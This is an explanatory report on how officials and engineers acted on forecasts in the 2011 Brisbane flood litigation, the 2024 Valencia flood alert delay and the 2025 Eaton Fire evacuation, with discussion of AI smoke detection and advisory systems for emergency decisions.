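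The judge found that the engineers had put keeping bridges open ahead of protecting the city, reversing the manual's priorities. During the flood, they never submerged a bridge by choosing to release more water. He allowed for exhaustion and hindsight, but did not treat the failure as a mistake made under pressure, because their approach had been wrong for days.

To win damages, the plaintiffs also had to show what would have happened if the dams had been operated differently. Ronald Christensen, a civil engineer from Utah, prepared ten simulations, and the defendants' lawyers cross-examined him for 22 days. The judge accepted three of the simulations. He rejected Christensen's view that a competent engineer had to use the eight-day forecast, because its reliability was open to doubt. He found that the one-day forecast was the most accurate but covered too short a period for planning releases.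 He concluded that a competent engineer had to use the four-day forecast, which looked far enough ahead and was reliable enough to use with due allowance for its errors.

Brisbane would have flooded even if the engineers had made better decisions. The modelling showed a peak flow of about 5,800 cubic metres a second from the tributaries alone, well above the damaging level. The best alternative open to the engineers would have reduced the peak at Moggill from about 10,700 to about 8,300. On the plaintiffs' case, only owners whose properties flooded because the flow exceeded 8,300 could recover their losses.

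### Professional practice and public authorities

Queensland's Civil Liability Act offered the defendants two protections. Under the first, in section 22, a professional is not negligent if they acted in a way that a significant number of respected practitioners widely accept as competent. For example, a surgeon who uses an accepted technique has this defence even if other surgeons prefer a different one.

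The defendants argued that flood engineers elsewhere relied on rain that had already fallen rather than forecasts. The judge found no such general practice in Australia. He also found that each dam's manual usually specifies whether to use forecasts, and that the engineers on duty don't decide this themselves. Accepted practice was to follow the manual, so engineers who had departed from theirs could not use accepted practice as a defence.

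The second protection, in section 36, covers public authorities. An authority is liable for the way it carries out its functions only if it acted so unreasonably that no authority with the same functions could properly consider the act reasonable. The trial judge held that section 36 did not apply. He found that Seqwater had not shown that a statute gave it the function of flood control, and that the claim concerned the negligence of individual engineers, who were not public authorities.

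He later assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State. SunWater and the State settled, and another judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the plaintiffs' law firm. Neilson (2021) reported in *Seqwater decision to be reviewed for potential High Court appeal* that the two had agreed to pay their share of almost 900 million Australian dollars. Seqwater continued its appeal alone.

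### Why the Court of Appeal cleared Seqwater

In September 2021, the New South Wales Court of Appeal set aside the findings against Seqwater in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons*. The three judges based their decision on section 36 and a different reading of the manual. They held that flood control was one of Seqwater's statutory functions and that its engineers' acts counted as its own. An authority can act only through its staff, so it would be odd to hold the two to different standards.

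They explained the difference between the standards with a scale of four kinds of conduct, which Hearsay, a Queensland legal journal, reproduces.

| Conduct that causes harm | Ordinary negligence | Section 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The right choice, although harm was foreseeable | Not liable | Not liable |
| An error of judgement that some people would have avoided | Not liable | Not liable |
| Something a reasonable person would not have done | Liable | Not liable |
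| Something nobody in that position could consider reasonable | Liable | Liable |

The third row is the important one, because a public authority can fail to take reasonable care and still owe nothing.

The appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take forecast rain into account, but disagreed about how to predict the lake level. The trial judge had held that the engineers should assume no further releases, since the manual referred to the "maximum" level and the lake would rise highest if no water was let out. The appeal judges thought "maximum" level naturally meant the level the lake would actually reach, with releases included.

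Whether the predicted lake level accounts for releases can change the strategy. Suppose the lake is at 67.3 metres, 600 million cubic metres will flow in over four days, and the engineers are releasing 1,400 cubic metres a second. If the flood storage were spread evenly over its depth, the lake would rise to about 71.7 metres without releases, which calls for W2 or W3. With releases, it would rise only to about 68.2 metres, so the engineers could stay in W1 and keep the bridges open.

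The judges accepted that some circularity was unavoidable. The engineers would be using their planned releases to choose the strategy that determines those releases, but the manual required them to repeat the calculation throughout the flood. The judges also thought that assuming no releases would lead engineers to protect the city when it was in no danger.

Most of the trial judge's findings for 6 to 9 January depended on his reading, so they failed once the appeal judges rejected it. The appeal judges accepted that conditions late on 7 January supported a move to W2 or W3, but said the evidence did not show that every competent engineer would have had to make it. They also noted that the earlier finding was based on a forecast that arrived only at 6:00 that evening.

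The engineers had acted reasonably in keeping Brisbane's drinking water on 2 January, when little rain was forecast. The decision on 10 January to heed the city council was also defensible, because the manual's figure of 4,000 was "scarcely precise" and a council official had just warned of damage below that figure.

The plaintiffs argued that Seqwater was liable even under section 36. The judges rejected this, partly because the four engineers had made their decisions by consensus and followed the senior engineer's strategy. Even if the engineers had departed from the manual, that would not by itself have proved a breach.

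It is therefore hard to tell whether Seqwater would have lost under the ordinary standard. Section 36 made the plaintiffs' task much harder, but the new reading of the manual had already removed the basis for most of the findings against the engineers.

### The High Court and the critics

The plaintiffs asked the High Court, Australia's highest court, for permission to appeal. The court's *Applications for Special Leave to Appeal* (2022) lists the hearing for 12 April 2022, and Hearsay reports that three judges refused permission that day. They did not consider the case "a suitable vehicle for a consideration of section 36". The Court of Appeal's decision therefore stands, but the High Court did not rule on whether that decision was right about section 36, the manual or the engineers.

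In their application, the plaintiffs argued that section 36 should not have replaced the ordinary standard, or that the Court of Appeal had misunderstood what the section required. They also argued that the appeal judges had reviewed such a large trial without proper restraint and had wrongly overturned the findings of negligence for 7, 8 and 9 January. The trial had produced more than 10,000 pages of transcript, while the appeal took ten days.

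The complaint about restraint is strongest where the trial judge relied on witnesses he had watched for weeks. It is weaker on the meaning of the manual, which appeal judges can read for themselves. They called it a practical document for engineers, not lawyers, and preferred to ask what an engineer could reasonably have taken it to mean. That is a sensible way to read instructions for a flood control room. But the trial judge did not believe the engineers had acted on a reasonable interpretation at the time, and one of them accepted in court that he could not remember how he had interpreted the manual during the flood.

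The weight given to the engineers' consensus is also open to question. Four engineers who work together and follow one senior colleague do not provide four independent opinions, and they would agree just as readily if they shared a mistake. But the test under section 36 is whether any authority could have thought the conduct reasonable, and agreement among experienced engineers is some evidence that one could.

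The law firm Barry Nilsson, in *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021), stresses how much plaintiffs now have to prove against public authorities, and puts the compensation lost in this case at around 440 million dollars. Crown Law, the Queensland government's lawyers, welcomed the greater scope to defend claims in its *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*. SunWater and the State paid for their part in the flood operations, while Seqwater, which owned the dams, paid nothing.

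### When declining to act on a forecast is negligent

Both courts held that these engineers had to take the forecasts into account, but neither held that engineers must do whatever a forecast implies. An operator who considers a forecast, doubts it for a good reason and waits is in a far better position than one who never looks at it.

Under the ordinary standard, a Queensland court considers how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, how burdensome the precaution was and how useful the risky activity is. The first three are close to the terms of the cost-loss rule. Waiting is therefore hardest to defend when the precaution imposes little burden, the possible harm is great and the forecast shows a substantial chance of it. Releasing floodwater on 8 January, even at the expense of flooding some bridges, meets these conditions much better than releasing drinking water on 2 January.

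A written rule to use forecasts affects whether ignoring them is negligent under the ordinary standard. Without such a rule, the engineers could have argued that relying on rain on the ground was a reasonable professional choice. Because the manual contained one, the trial judge treated their failure to use forecasts as strong evidence of negligence. Breaking the rule still matters when section 36 protects a public authority, but it is not enough to make the authority liable. A private company running a dam under the same manual might not have that protection.

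This gives agencies mixed incentives when they write rules about an AI system. If a manual requires staff to consider every recommendation, a court may hold them to it, so a cautious lawyer might prefer vaguer wording. Queensland's law created the opposite incentive by protecting dam owners who followed an approved manual. With either wording, an agency's log of rejected recommendations may become evidence in court years later, when the staff have forgotten their reasons.

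The Brisbane engineers received a rain forecast and had to work out the strategy themselves. An AI program that recommended a strategy would first have to predict the lake level, and its developers would have to decide whether that prediction should account for water released from the dam. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal gave opposite answers to that question. With the same forecast and manual, a program built on one court's reading could therefore recommend protecting the city while a program built on the other's recommended keeping the bridges open. An engineer who overruled either program would be rejecting a legal interpretation as well as a prediction, perhaps without knowing it.

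All of this concerns civil claims for damages in one Australian state. Different tests apply in criminal inquiries, such as the one after the 2024 flood in Valencia, and under laws written for AI.

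## Valencia 2024, when the public alert came late

Flash floods killed 234 people in the Spanish province of Valencia after a storm on 29 October 2024. Emergency officials had weather forecasts and automatic readings of rain and river flow, but they did not send an alert to mobile phones until 20:11, when several towns were already under water. A judge is investigating whether two officials committed a crime. In the Brisbane case, the engineers' employers faced only claims for damages.

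No AI adviser was involved. The forecasts and gauges only informed officials, who had to decide what to do. The difficulty of getting information from a screen to somebody who can act on it also applies to AI. A trained model might have predicted the flood earlier, but its forecast would have gone to the same overloaded emergency centre.

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the investigating judge in the flooded town of Catarroja, sets the official death toll by deciding case by case whether the flood caused a death. In October 2026 she raised the toll to 234 by adding a 73-year-old man injured when his house flooded, according to RTVE's *La jueza eleva a 234 la cifra oficial de víctimas mortales* (2026). In November she excluded a man who fell down his stairs in a power cut the morning after the flood, and six other cases were still under review, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana deniega la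 condición de víctima* (a *dana* is this type of storm). The toll was still 234 on 2 December 2026, according to Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Benetússer afirma a la jueza de la dana*.

### Who had the readings and who could send the alert

The state weather agency, AEMET, issued the forecasts. The Júcar river authority, also a state body, ran an automatic system that collected data on rainfall, river flows and reservoir levels and sent it to the regional government's emergency centre at fixed intervals. Only the regional government could send an ES-Alert, a message to every phone in a chosen area. Under its flood plan, that decision belonged to the plan's director. Emilio Argüeso, the region's emergencies secretary, held that role until the region raised the emergency level that afternoon. His superior, the regional minister Salomé Pradas, then took over.

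| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Catarroja's town hall received the red weather warning |
| 12:02 | Police in Riba-roja radioed that the Poyo ravine was full |
| 13:07 | Police reported that the ravine had overflowed and trapped people in cars |
| 15:00 | The region called an emergency meeting for 17:00 |
| About 15:30 | The rain picked up again |
| About 17:10 | The meeting began |
| 18:38 | Technicians emailed an agreed alert text to the control room |
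| About 19:00 | The meeting resumed after a break of about 45 minutes |
| 20:11 | The alert reached phones |

Catarroja's mayor testified that the red warning and a later warning of high river flows reached the towns, according to Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Catarroja tacha de inútil el ES-Alert del 29O*. The University of Valencia had suspended all its activities because of the forecast. But a forecast of extreme rain over a province doesn't identify which ravine will flood which street. The mayor of Benetússer, where 11 people died, said her town was on alert for rain, not for floods, and never expected the Poyo to reach it.

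An early flood seemed to be passing, according to police recordings published in Infobae's *La jueza de la dana une a la causa comunicaciones* (2026). By 13:24 it had not rained upstream in Chiva for more than an hour, and witnesses thought the water might have dropped slightly. Fire commanders withdrew the crews watching the ravine before 15:00, according to El Español's *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026). The region had not deployed its environmental officers to watch the rivers either. When the rain returned, the emergency centre therefore depended heavily on someone reading the gauges.

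### Three hours to send a message

Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, described the meeting in testimony to a parliamentary inquiry (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). At about 17:15 he suggested sending a mass message to phones in Utiel, an inland town where people were stranded on roofs. He raised the idea again when the river authority described what might happen at Forata Dam, on the Magro river. His first draft recommended that people get to high places immediately and wait for further messages.

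José Miguel Basset, from the fire service, worried that this might cause a stampede. The technicians then agreed on a milder text asking people to stay at home as a precaution, and emailed it to the control room at 18:38. But they had instructions not to send it without the plan director's authorisation. Political officials wanted to inform the mayors first and set up a video call, but no mayor managed to join. There was also debate about whether the director had the legal power to restrict people's movements. Rallo (2025), in *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*, adds that changes to the Spanish and Valencian wording took time.

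While officials were discussing what to tell the public, the regional president's chief of staff, José Manuel Cuenca, texted Pradas that there should be no confinement. Cuenca maintains that his comments were not binding orders, according to Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026). The alert sent at 20:11 only recommended avoiding travel.

The worry about a stampede was legitimate, but officials needed to weigh it against the harm of waiting. Suppose that an alert would cause one death on average, from panic or car crashes, and would save fifty people if a deadly flood came. The cost-loss rule then favors sending it whenever the chance of such a flood is above 2%. With people already on roofs in Utiel and a dam in an emergency, the chance was surely much higher. These figures are invented, but a false alert would have to do enormous harm to justify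 waiting three hours.

The agreed text had been in the control room for 93 minutes before the alert went out. Most of the delay was not technical. The judge has noted that the system was fully operational and that a technician validated the message in 2 minutes and 35 seconds, according to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*.

### What each side says it knew

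Miguel Polo, the river authority's president, told the same inquiry that the automatic readings never stopped and that the region had enough information to warn the public by 17:00 at the latest (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). The river authority had no power to manage emergencies, and he assumed that the emergency centre was using the authority's data and passing them to town halls. He also said that Pradas responded to the news about Forata by saying that the region would not evacuate anyone, and that he then asked, at about 17:00, for a message to the public.

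Regional technicians say they assumed that the river authority, which attended by video link, would report any rise in the Poyo. It didn't, and El Español reports that Polo acknowledged giving no such warning, although giving one was part of his job. The river authority says that interpreting the data was up to the emergency technicians. Polo told the inquiry that his organisation had not made a single mistake.

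Pradas's lawyers go further and allege an "information blackout" by the river authority. In her appeal, they also argue that there was no protocol for using the alert system, that the discussion she joined concerned Forata rather than the Poyo, and that nobody told the meeting the firefighters had left the ravine, according to *Pradas appeals ruling to keep Valencia flood case open*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. Her lawyers also say that she did not write the alerts. She has acknowledged writing notes on the draft, according to defence sources in Diari València's *Salomé Pradas admits writing Es-Alert notes*.

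Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the judge rejected the complaint about missing information, holding that the river authority and AEMET had provided enough, and again declined to make Polo a suspect. This is an investigating judge's assessment of the evidence so far, and no trial court has tested it.

### Where the chain broke

The two sides' accounts of the Poyo can be reconciled, because the readings could have arrived automatically all afternoon without anyone in the meeting mentioning them. The river authority assumed that the emergency centre was reading the data, while the technicians took the authority's silence to mean that nothing important had changed. This was reliance on a silent alarm, in which people as well as a screen gave no warning.

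If Polo is right, the warning process failed because the emergency centre either did not read the data or did not understand them. He pointed out that maps showing which areas a given flow would flood had been available since 2012. An official told to expect 1,000 cubic metres a second could look up the affected streets, but the emergency centre still had to find the reading, open the right map and work out whom to warn on a day when its emergency line received 19,000 calls. Suárez said there was no time to sort those calls and bring the important ones to the meeting.

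If the regional officials are right, the failure was in sending the warning, because a raw reading was no substitute for a spoken one. Polo's own conduct gives this some support. When he was worried about Forata, the river authority told the region directly that the dam would release more than 1,000 cubic metres a second, rather than relying on the automatic feed, and he asked for a public message.

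At Forata, however, the information did get through. The river authority explained the danger, and Suárez looked up the dam's emergency plan, saw predicted depths of four to seven metres in some towns, and proposed a message. Nobody with authority approved this recommendation in time, whereas in the Poyo case the main problem was that nobody had turned the data into a recommendation.

The Forata dam held, but flooding from the Poyo ravine caused much of the disaster. The dam deserved attention because its failure could have been catastrophic, but an emergency office that can discuss only one danger at a time needs another way to notice other dangers as they develop.

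### What an earlier alert could have done

An earlier alert would have helped some towns more than others. Utiel had been flooded for about three hours when the meeting began, so no decision made at the meeting could have warned it in time. In Catarroja, the police chief told the mayor at about 18:00 that the ravine was starting to overflow. An alert at 17:20, when the judge thinks a message could have been fully effective, would have come about 40 minutes before that call, but an alert at 18:38 would have come after it. Water reached Benetússer at about 19:30, so an alert at 18:38 would still have given people there about 50 minutes' warning. At 20:11 the water in Benetússer's streets was a metre and a half deep.

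These lead times apply only if officials sent the alert to the right area. Suárez first suggested a message for Utiel, then one for towns below Forata. If officials had sent either message only to those places, people beside the Poyo might not have received it. The judge's conclusion about 17:20 therefore depends both on whether the meeting could have acted on Suárez's idea at once and on whether the alert would have covered the area around the Poyo.

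The alert's wording mattered as much as its timing. Anyone in a ground-floor flat who obeyed the agreed text would have stayed where the water was about to come in. In November 2026 the judge called confinement the wrong measure for ground floors and garages (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*). Suárez's discarded first draft, written with a dam failure in mind, would have been better advice beside the Poyo. The agreed text might still have saved people who were out driving, so it's hard to say how many lives sending it at 18:38 would have saved. Suárez said he couldn't know whether it would have saved any.

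### The criminal investigation

The judge named Pradas and Argüeso as suspects in March 2025, and they remain the only ones. She is investigating negligent homicide and negligent injury. By the flood's second anniversary, 690 people had appeared before her, and she had extended the investigation to 30 April 2027, according to Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026). In Spain, an investigating judge gathers evidence and decides whether a case should go to trial. No court has yet found anyone criminally responsible.

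The judge's view of the alert has been consistent. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports that in a February 2025 order she called it notably late and wrong in its content, because many victims died at home, in garages or in the street. Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 she saw "clear indications" that deaths in La Torre, a district of the city of Valencia, were avoidable if the two suspects had done their jobs. Her assessment carries more weight than an allegation by one of the parties, but it is still provisional.

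The crime under investigation is negligent homicide, and a person who fails to act can be guilty of it only if they had a legal duty to protect the victims, which Spanish lawyers call the position of guarantor. Valencia's regional High Court refused in March and April 2026 to investigate Carlos Mazón, regional president during the floods, partly because his office didn't automatically give him that duty. It also found no solid evidence that he had taken part in the decision about the alert. Mazón has since joined the proceedings with a lawyer but is not a suspect. *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* (Marco, 2026) reports that the investigating judge has ruled out open-ended inquiries into the mayors, who in her view had no such duty either.

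The High Court also doubted that the late and mistaken alert had caused the deaths, and told the judge that she would need evidence of a causal link for each one. This is harder to prove than in Brisbane, where engineers could model how much lower the river would have been. In Valencia, the court has to establish when the water reached a particular garage, whether the victim's phone would have received an earlier alert, and whether the victim would have obeyed it. That may be possible for someone who went down to move a car at 19:30, but it is much harder for someone already trapped at 18:10.

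### What an advisory system would have needed

A better forecast alone might have changed little, because the region already had more information than it used. Polo doubts that automatic early warning systems for ravines can offer much in most cases, and prefers weather warnings and live rain readings. The published tests of Google's flood model allow an error of two days, so they don't show whether it could give useful warning for a ravine that fills within hours.

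A named recipient would have dealt with the mutual assumption about the Poyo. If one duty officer had been responsible for only that ravine, staff at the river authority would have known whom to call, and the people in the meeting would have known whom to ask. This arrangement needs no AI, but it would have taken one officer's time, which was scarce that afternoon.

That officer would also have needed an explicit recommendation that named a place and an action. "Poyo flow rising" leaves the officer to work out whom to alert and what to tell them, whereas the officer can simply approve or refuse "Alert Paiporta, Catarroja and Benetússer now: go upstairs and keep out of garages". A program could draft this from the gauge reading and the flood maps, and officials could approve the wording in both languages months in advance. Approving it early would have removed the argument over accents, though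 not the worry about a stampede.

Requiring officials to acknowledge messages would have revealed an unread one within minutes. If the officer didn't answer within five minutes, the system could call a deputy. It could also ask the plan's director to accept or refuse the recommendation and give a reason, so that any delay would be recorded as a decision. But officials can acknowledge a message without agreeing with it. Pradas was in the meeting where Suárez proposed his message, so a button on her screen might only have documented the delay. And if the system required an answer every time the water rose in any ravine, officials would soon press the button without reading the message.

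Giving the software authority to send the alert is the only one of these measures that would have bypassed the 93-minute wait. Suppose it had been set to send the agreed text unless the director objected within ten minutes. Without an objection, the alert would have gone out at 18:48, 83 minutes earlier than it did, but it would have advised people to stay at home, and the system would no longer have been advisory. In Rotterdam, a computer has this kind of authority over a barrier, but closing the barrier is nearly always the safe response to a forecast of high water. A phone alert has to give different advice to a driver, a family on the ground floor and a town below a dam.

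The region could instead have let a duty technician send the alert. Suárez said that technicians would never decide on their own to send a mass alert or confine people indoors, but that he could dispatch crews to a forest fire immediately under an agreed protocol. A similar protocol could let the duty technician send a prepared message once the flow in a ravine passed a set level. It might have triggered an alert at noon on 29 October, when the Poyo overflowed, the rain stopped, and the commanders sent the firefighters away. It would sometimes produce similar alerts.

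## Wildfire detection and advice to incident commanders

Fire agencies in the western United States use AI to search camera images for smoke. A false alarm takes a dispatcher only a few minutes to check, so these agencies can tolerate far more of them than Valencia's officials could have with mass phone alerts. Once a fire is large, commanders need to know where it will spread, where crews could stop it and whom to evacuate. Computer models can help, but the commanders at the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in January 2025 had no working forecast of its spread. The county's evacuation software only delivered orders that people had already decided on.

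### From a camera to a fire engine

ALERTCalifornia is a network of about 1,300 cameras run by the University of California, San Diego. Power companies and CAL FIRE, the state's firefighting agency, provide most of its budget of up to $14 million a year, according to Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026).

Government Technology reports that the cameras turn a full circle every two minutes and can see about 60 miles on a clear day. An AI model searches the images for changes that look like smoke. A single camera shows only the smoke's direction, so the system compares views from several cameras to locate it.

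The AI marks suspected smoke with a red box and alerts a CAL FIRE command centre. Staff there look at the image and decide whether it shows a wildfire, a farmer's planned burn or fog. They can also point and zoom a second camera at each site. *As California Fires Worsen, Can AI Come to the Rescue?* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2023) describes a battalion chief who woke just before 3 a.m. during the 2023 pilot to a text saying that an anomaly "has been confirmed in your area of interest". Commanders then decide how many engines to send, whether to use aircraft, or whether just to watch the fire.

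CAL FIRE and ALERTCalifornia's fire detection AI only provides information. All 21 CAL FIRE dispatch centres have had access to it since September 2023, according to the California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*.

Pano AI, which sells a similar service, has its own staff check every alert before the customer sees it. Its chief executive told KBIA in *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that the system once mistook a snow blower for smoke. Staff review spares fire agencies many false alarms, but it also lets the company's reviewers stop an alert. If a reviewer mistakes real smoke for dust, the agency may never know that the AI had found a fire.

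### How many fires the AI finds first

The only detailed figures on false alarms come from the first two months of CAL FIRE's pilot. The AI raised 128 alerts before anyone had called 911, and 77 of them turned out to be fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023). The other 51, about 40%, were not confirmed as fires, although some may have been real smoke from a planned burn. Even at five minutes each, checking them would have taken little more than four hours in total, shared among six command centres. The workload was larger if staff had discarded other alerts before that count.

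Later figures do not include false alarms. Rogers reports in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* that the network detected 1,668 fires in 2024, 636 of them before a 911 call. CAL FIRE's intelligence chief, Phillip SeLegue, told KBIA that the cameras found 915 fires before the public reported them in 2025. Infobae, summarising a New York Times report, says that the AI has been first to identify 51% of the state's fires since 2023.

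These figures can't all describe the same set of fires. If 915 were 51% of the total, California would have had about 1,800 wildfires in 2025, but the state records more than 7,000 in a typical recent year. The 51% probably refers to a smaller group, such as fires within view of a camera. CAL FIRE and ALERTCalifornia appear to have supplied most of the figures, and both have an interest in showing that the cameras work. An independent evaluation would need to count the fires the AI missed as well as its false alarms.

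Estimates of the time gained vary even more. In the 2023 pilot, alerts sometimes came more than 20 minutes before the first call. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026), a meteorologist at Arizona Public Service, a power company that uses Pano's cameras, put the average lead there at about 45 minutes. In The Malibu Times' *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*, ALERTCalifornia's founder, Neal Driscoll, claims a lead of up to two and a half hours, but that is the best case and little guide to a typical fire.

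A lead of 20 minutes can matter a great deal, because a fire that spreads outward at a steady rate covers four times as much ground after 40 minutes as after 20. The benefit is greatest in remote areas and at night, because people are unlikely to see the smoke. A CAL FIRE battalion chief told the Los Angeles Times that crews had put out a few fires for which no 911 call ever came.

CAL FIRE aims to keep 95% of its fires to 10 acres or less, according to CBS News. The number of fires found early doesn't show how much the AI contributes to that target, since some small fires would have stayed small anyway. A better test would compare similar fires in similar weather, with and without an early alert.

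### Advice on fighting large fires

Agencies have used the Wildland Fire Decision Support System for fires on federal land since 2009. It combines maps of homes, water supplies and other things at risk with weather data and fire models. One model simulates the same fire hundreds or thousands of times under different possible weather conditions. If the fire reaches a town in 150 of 1,000 runs, the estimated probability is 15%. The model normally leaves out the effect of firefighting.

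An agency administrator, such as a national forest supervisor, chooses the strategy and records the reasons in the system. The incident commander decides how to carry it out. The US Forest Service has also sent risk-assistance teams to some large fires. Their analysts and experienced fire managers help the administrator compare options, for example by weighing the danger to crews on a steep ridge against the chance of stopping the fire there.

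Some wildfire maps come from trained models. In 2017, O'Connor, Calkin and Thompson described a model trained on the edges of past fires to predict where crews could probably hold a new one, such as along a road or river. Local managers can use these maps before the fire season to divide a forest into blocks with defensible boundaries. During a fire, the map is in effect advice on where to put a control line, but the commander can reject it if, say, a bridge on the only access road is too weak for a bulldozer.

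Managers don't always use such advice to make decisions. Noble and Paveglio interviewed fire managers for *Exploring Adoption of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System* (2020) and found that many used the system mainly to document decisions. An administrator who has already chosen a strategy can fill in the required record without learning anything from the model, so records of regular use don't show whether the advice influenced decisions.

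Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues studied the managers' own preferences in *Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making* (2013). They gave federal fire managers a choice experiment, a survey that asked them to choose between hypothetical options describing fires with different possible damage and different probabilities of that damage. The answers suggested that managers may send too many resources when damage is unlikely or would be small.

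The cost-loss rule shows how this could happen. Suppose extra crews cost $500,000 and would prevent $20 million in damage if the fire reached a group of cabins. They are worth sending if the fire has more than a 2.5% chance of reaching the cabins. A manager who treats a 1% chance as 5% will send them anyway. But managers answering a survey lose nothing by choosing badly, and at a real fire they may have to explain the decision to the cabins' owners.

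Both studies predate today's AI tools. They don't show whether managers would trust a more accurate model, but they suggest why accuracy alone might not change decisions. A manager who uses the system only for paperwork won't notice the improvement, and one who overweights small risks may still override a correct estimate of 1%.

### The evacuation of west Altadena

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, a community north-east of central Los Angeles. It killed 19 people, 18 of whom were found west of Lake Avenue, a street that runs through the community, according to CBS News' *Independent report finds that Eaton Fire evacuation orders were not delayed*. People east of the street began receiving evacuation orders that evening, but the orders for the west side came eight hours later.

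Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds stopped all aircraft operations |
| 7:26 p.m. | The first evacuation orders went out, for areas east of Lake Avenue |
| 9:00 p.m. | The orders reached as far west as Lake Avenue |
| 11:49 p.m. | A fire department battalion chief reported a burning building west of it |
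| 12:55 a.m. | A sheriff's deputy reported a house on fire west of it |
| 2:18 a.m. | A chief at the command post heard that the fire was moving west and began choosing zones |
| 2:33 a.m. | A police officer reported a whole block on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The zones reached the county's emergency centre |
| 3:25 a.m. | Orders went out for most of west Altadena |
| 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front was one block west of Lake Avenue |

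The commanders, mainly from the fire and sheriff's departments, decided which areas to evacuate. A representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management passed their decision to colleagues at the emergency centre, who sent the alerts through Genasys software. The software held a map of evacuation zones and could send a message to every phone in the chosen zones. The map was computerised and delivery was automatic, but people still had to notice the danger, choose the zones and relay them by phone or text.

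The county had expanded its Genasys contract only that November, and just four staff members had been trained on the new software (Associated Press, 2025). The emergency office had 37 full-time employees, compared with more than 200 in New York City, according to PBS SoCal's *After-action report finds outdated, unclear and contradictory alerts hampered Eaton fire evacuations*. The official after-action review, by the consultants McChrystal Group, also found that the county's rules didn't make clear who was responsible for issuing warnings and orders (summarized in Los Angeles County, 2025).

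These weaknesses explain some of the delay. The alert reached people's phones 67 minutes after the chief decided to expand the evacuation. But even if the decision had been relayed instantly, the order would not have gone out until 2:18, about two and a half hours after the battalion chief's report from the west side.

The commanders had treated Lake Avenue as a wide safety margin. A 1993 fire had first spread east, and this one did too, destroying homes in Kinneloa Mesa and Sierra Madre. Without aircraft to observe the mountains, the commanders didn't see that it was also spreading west. According to Los Angeles County, the emergency office was not told to send any alerts for the fire between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m. because the fire department believed it had already covered every area at risk.

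The Fire Safety Research Institute, which reviewed the fires for California's governor, found that a paramedic crew in west Altadena had reported embers falling "like snow" and buildings on fire. The crew wasn't assigned to the Eaton Fire, so its report never reached the commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026). Sheriff's deputies were already going door to door there, more than three hours before the first alert. As in Valencia, the information didn't reach anyone who could act on it.

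### Whether the order was late

Citygate, which the county hired at the fire department's request, concluded that the commanders had not delayed the order. They began expanding the evacuation as soon as they learned of the danger, and the order went out before the main front crossed Lake Avenue.

The main front is a poor measure of when residents were in danger, because embers and fallen power lines can set houses alight well ahead of it. Citygate's own timeline shows a whole block burning west of Lake Avenue almost an hour before the order. California's state auditor instead measured how close any fire was to each zone, and found that nine zones in west Altadena received their orders only when the fire was within half a mile or already burning inside them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026). A zone in the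 heart of Altadena never received an order by phone. The county blamed a system issue and said residents could have learned of the order in other ways.

Citygate asked whether the commanders acted promptly on what they knew, and its evidence that they did is fairly strong from 2:18 onwards. The auditor asked instead whether residents were warned in time, and they weren't. A commander may not be to blame for failing to act on a report that never arrived, but the organisation that failed to deliver it is still responsible for the delay.

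The reviewers also disagreed for a time about whether the commanders had turned down good advice. McChrystal Group first reported that a fire officer in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that they evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada. The commanders didn't recall this. Citygate then found text messages, which the officer had sent just after the call, that named only two zones in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) amended the account to say that the messages "do not confirm" the suggestion. They make it less likely, since an officer who texted two zone numbers would probably have followed up on a much larger evacuation. But the call lasted six minutes, and the texts may not cover everything said in it. A log of recommendations and replies would have shown whether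 the officer made the suggestion and how the commanders responded.

In these reviews, no court or legal finding has yet held anyone responsible for the delay. The county says its after-action reviews are meant to help it improve, not to assign blame. In February 2026, California's attorney general began investigating whether race, age or disability discrimination affected the response in west Altadena, a historically Black community (Los Angeles Times, *California launches civil rights probe into botched evacuations in historically Black Altadena*, 2026). Citygate found no evidence of such bias in the commanders' decisions. The county disputes several of the auditor's findings, according to Canyon News' *State Audit Says Palisades Fire Alerts Came Too Late*.

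### What better software could have shown

An AI smoke detector would have added little, because the commanders already knew about the fire and needed to know where it was going. Citygate Associates argue that a fire-spread model would not have worked that night even if one had been ready. Analysts have to correct such models with regular observations, which the grounded aircraft couldn't supply, and the models predict how fire moves through vegetation, not from house to house.

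This objection also applies to a trained AI model, unless the model has another source of observations. FireGuard, a National Guard programme that uses satellites to map a fire's hottest areas every 15 to 45 minutes, was one such source. Its images show that the fire moved a long way west through the mountains between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m., out of the commanders' sight. Citygate used the images to reconstruct the fire afterwards, but the commanders didn't have them that night.

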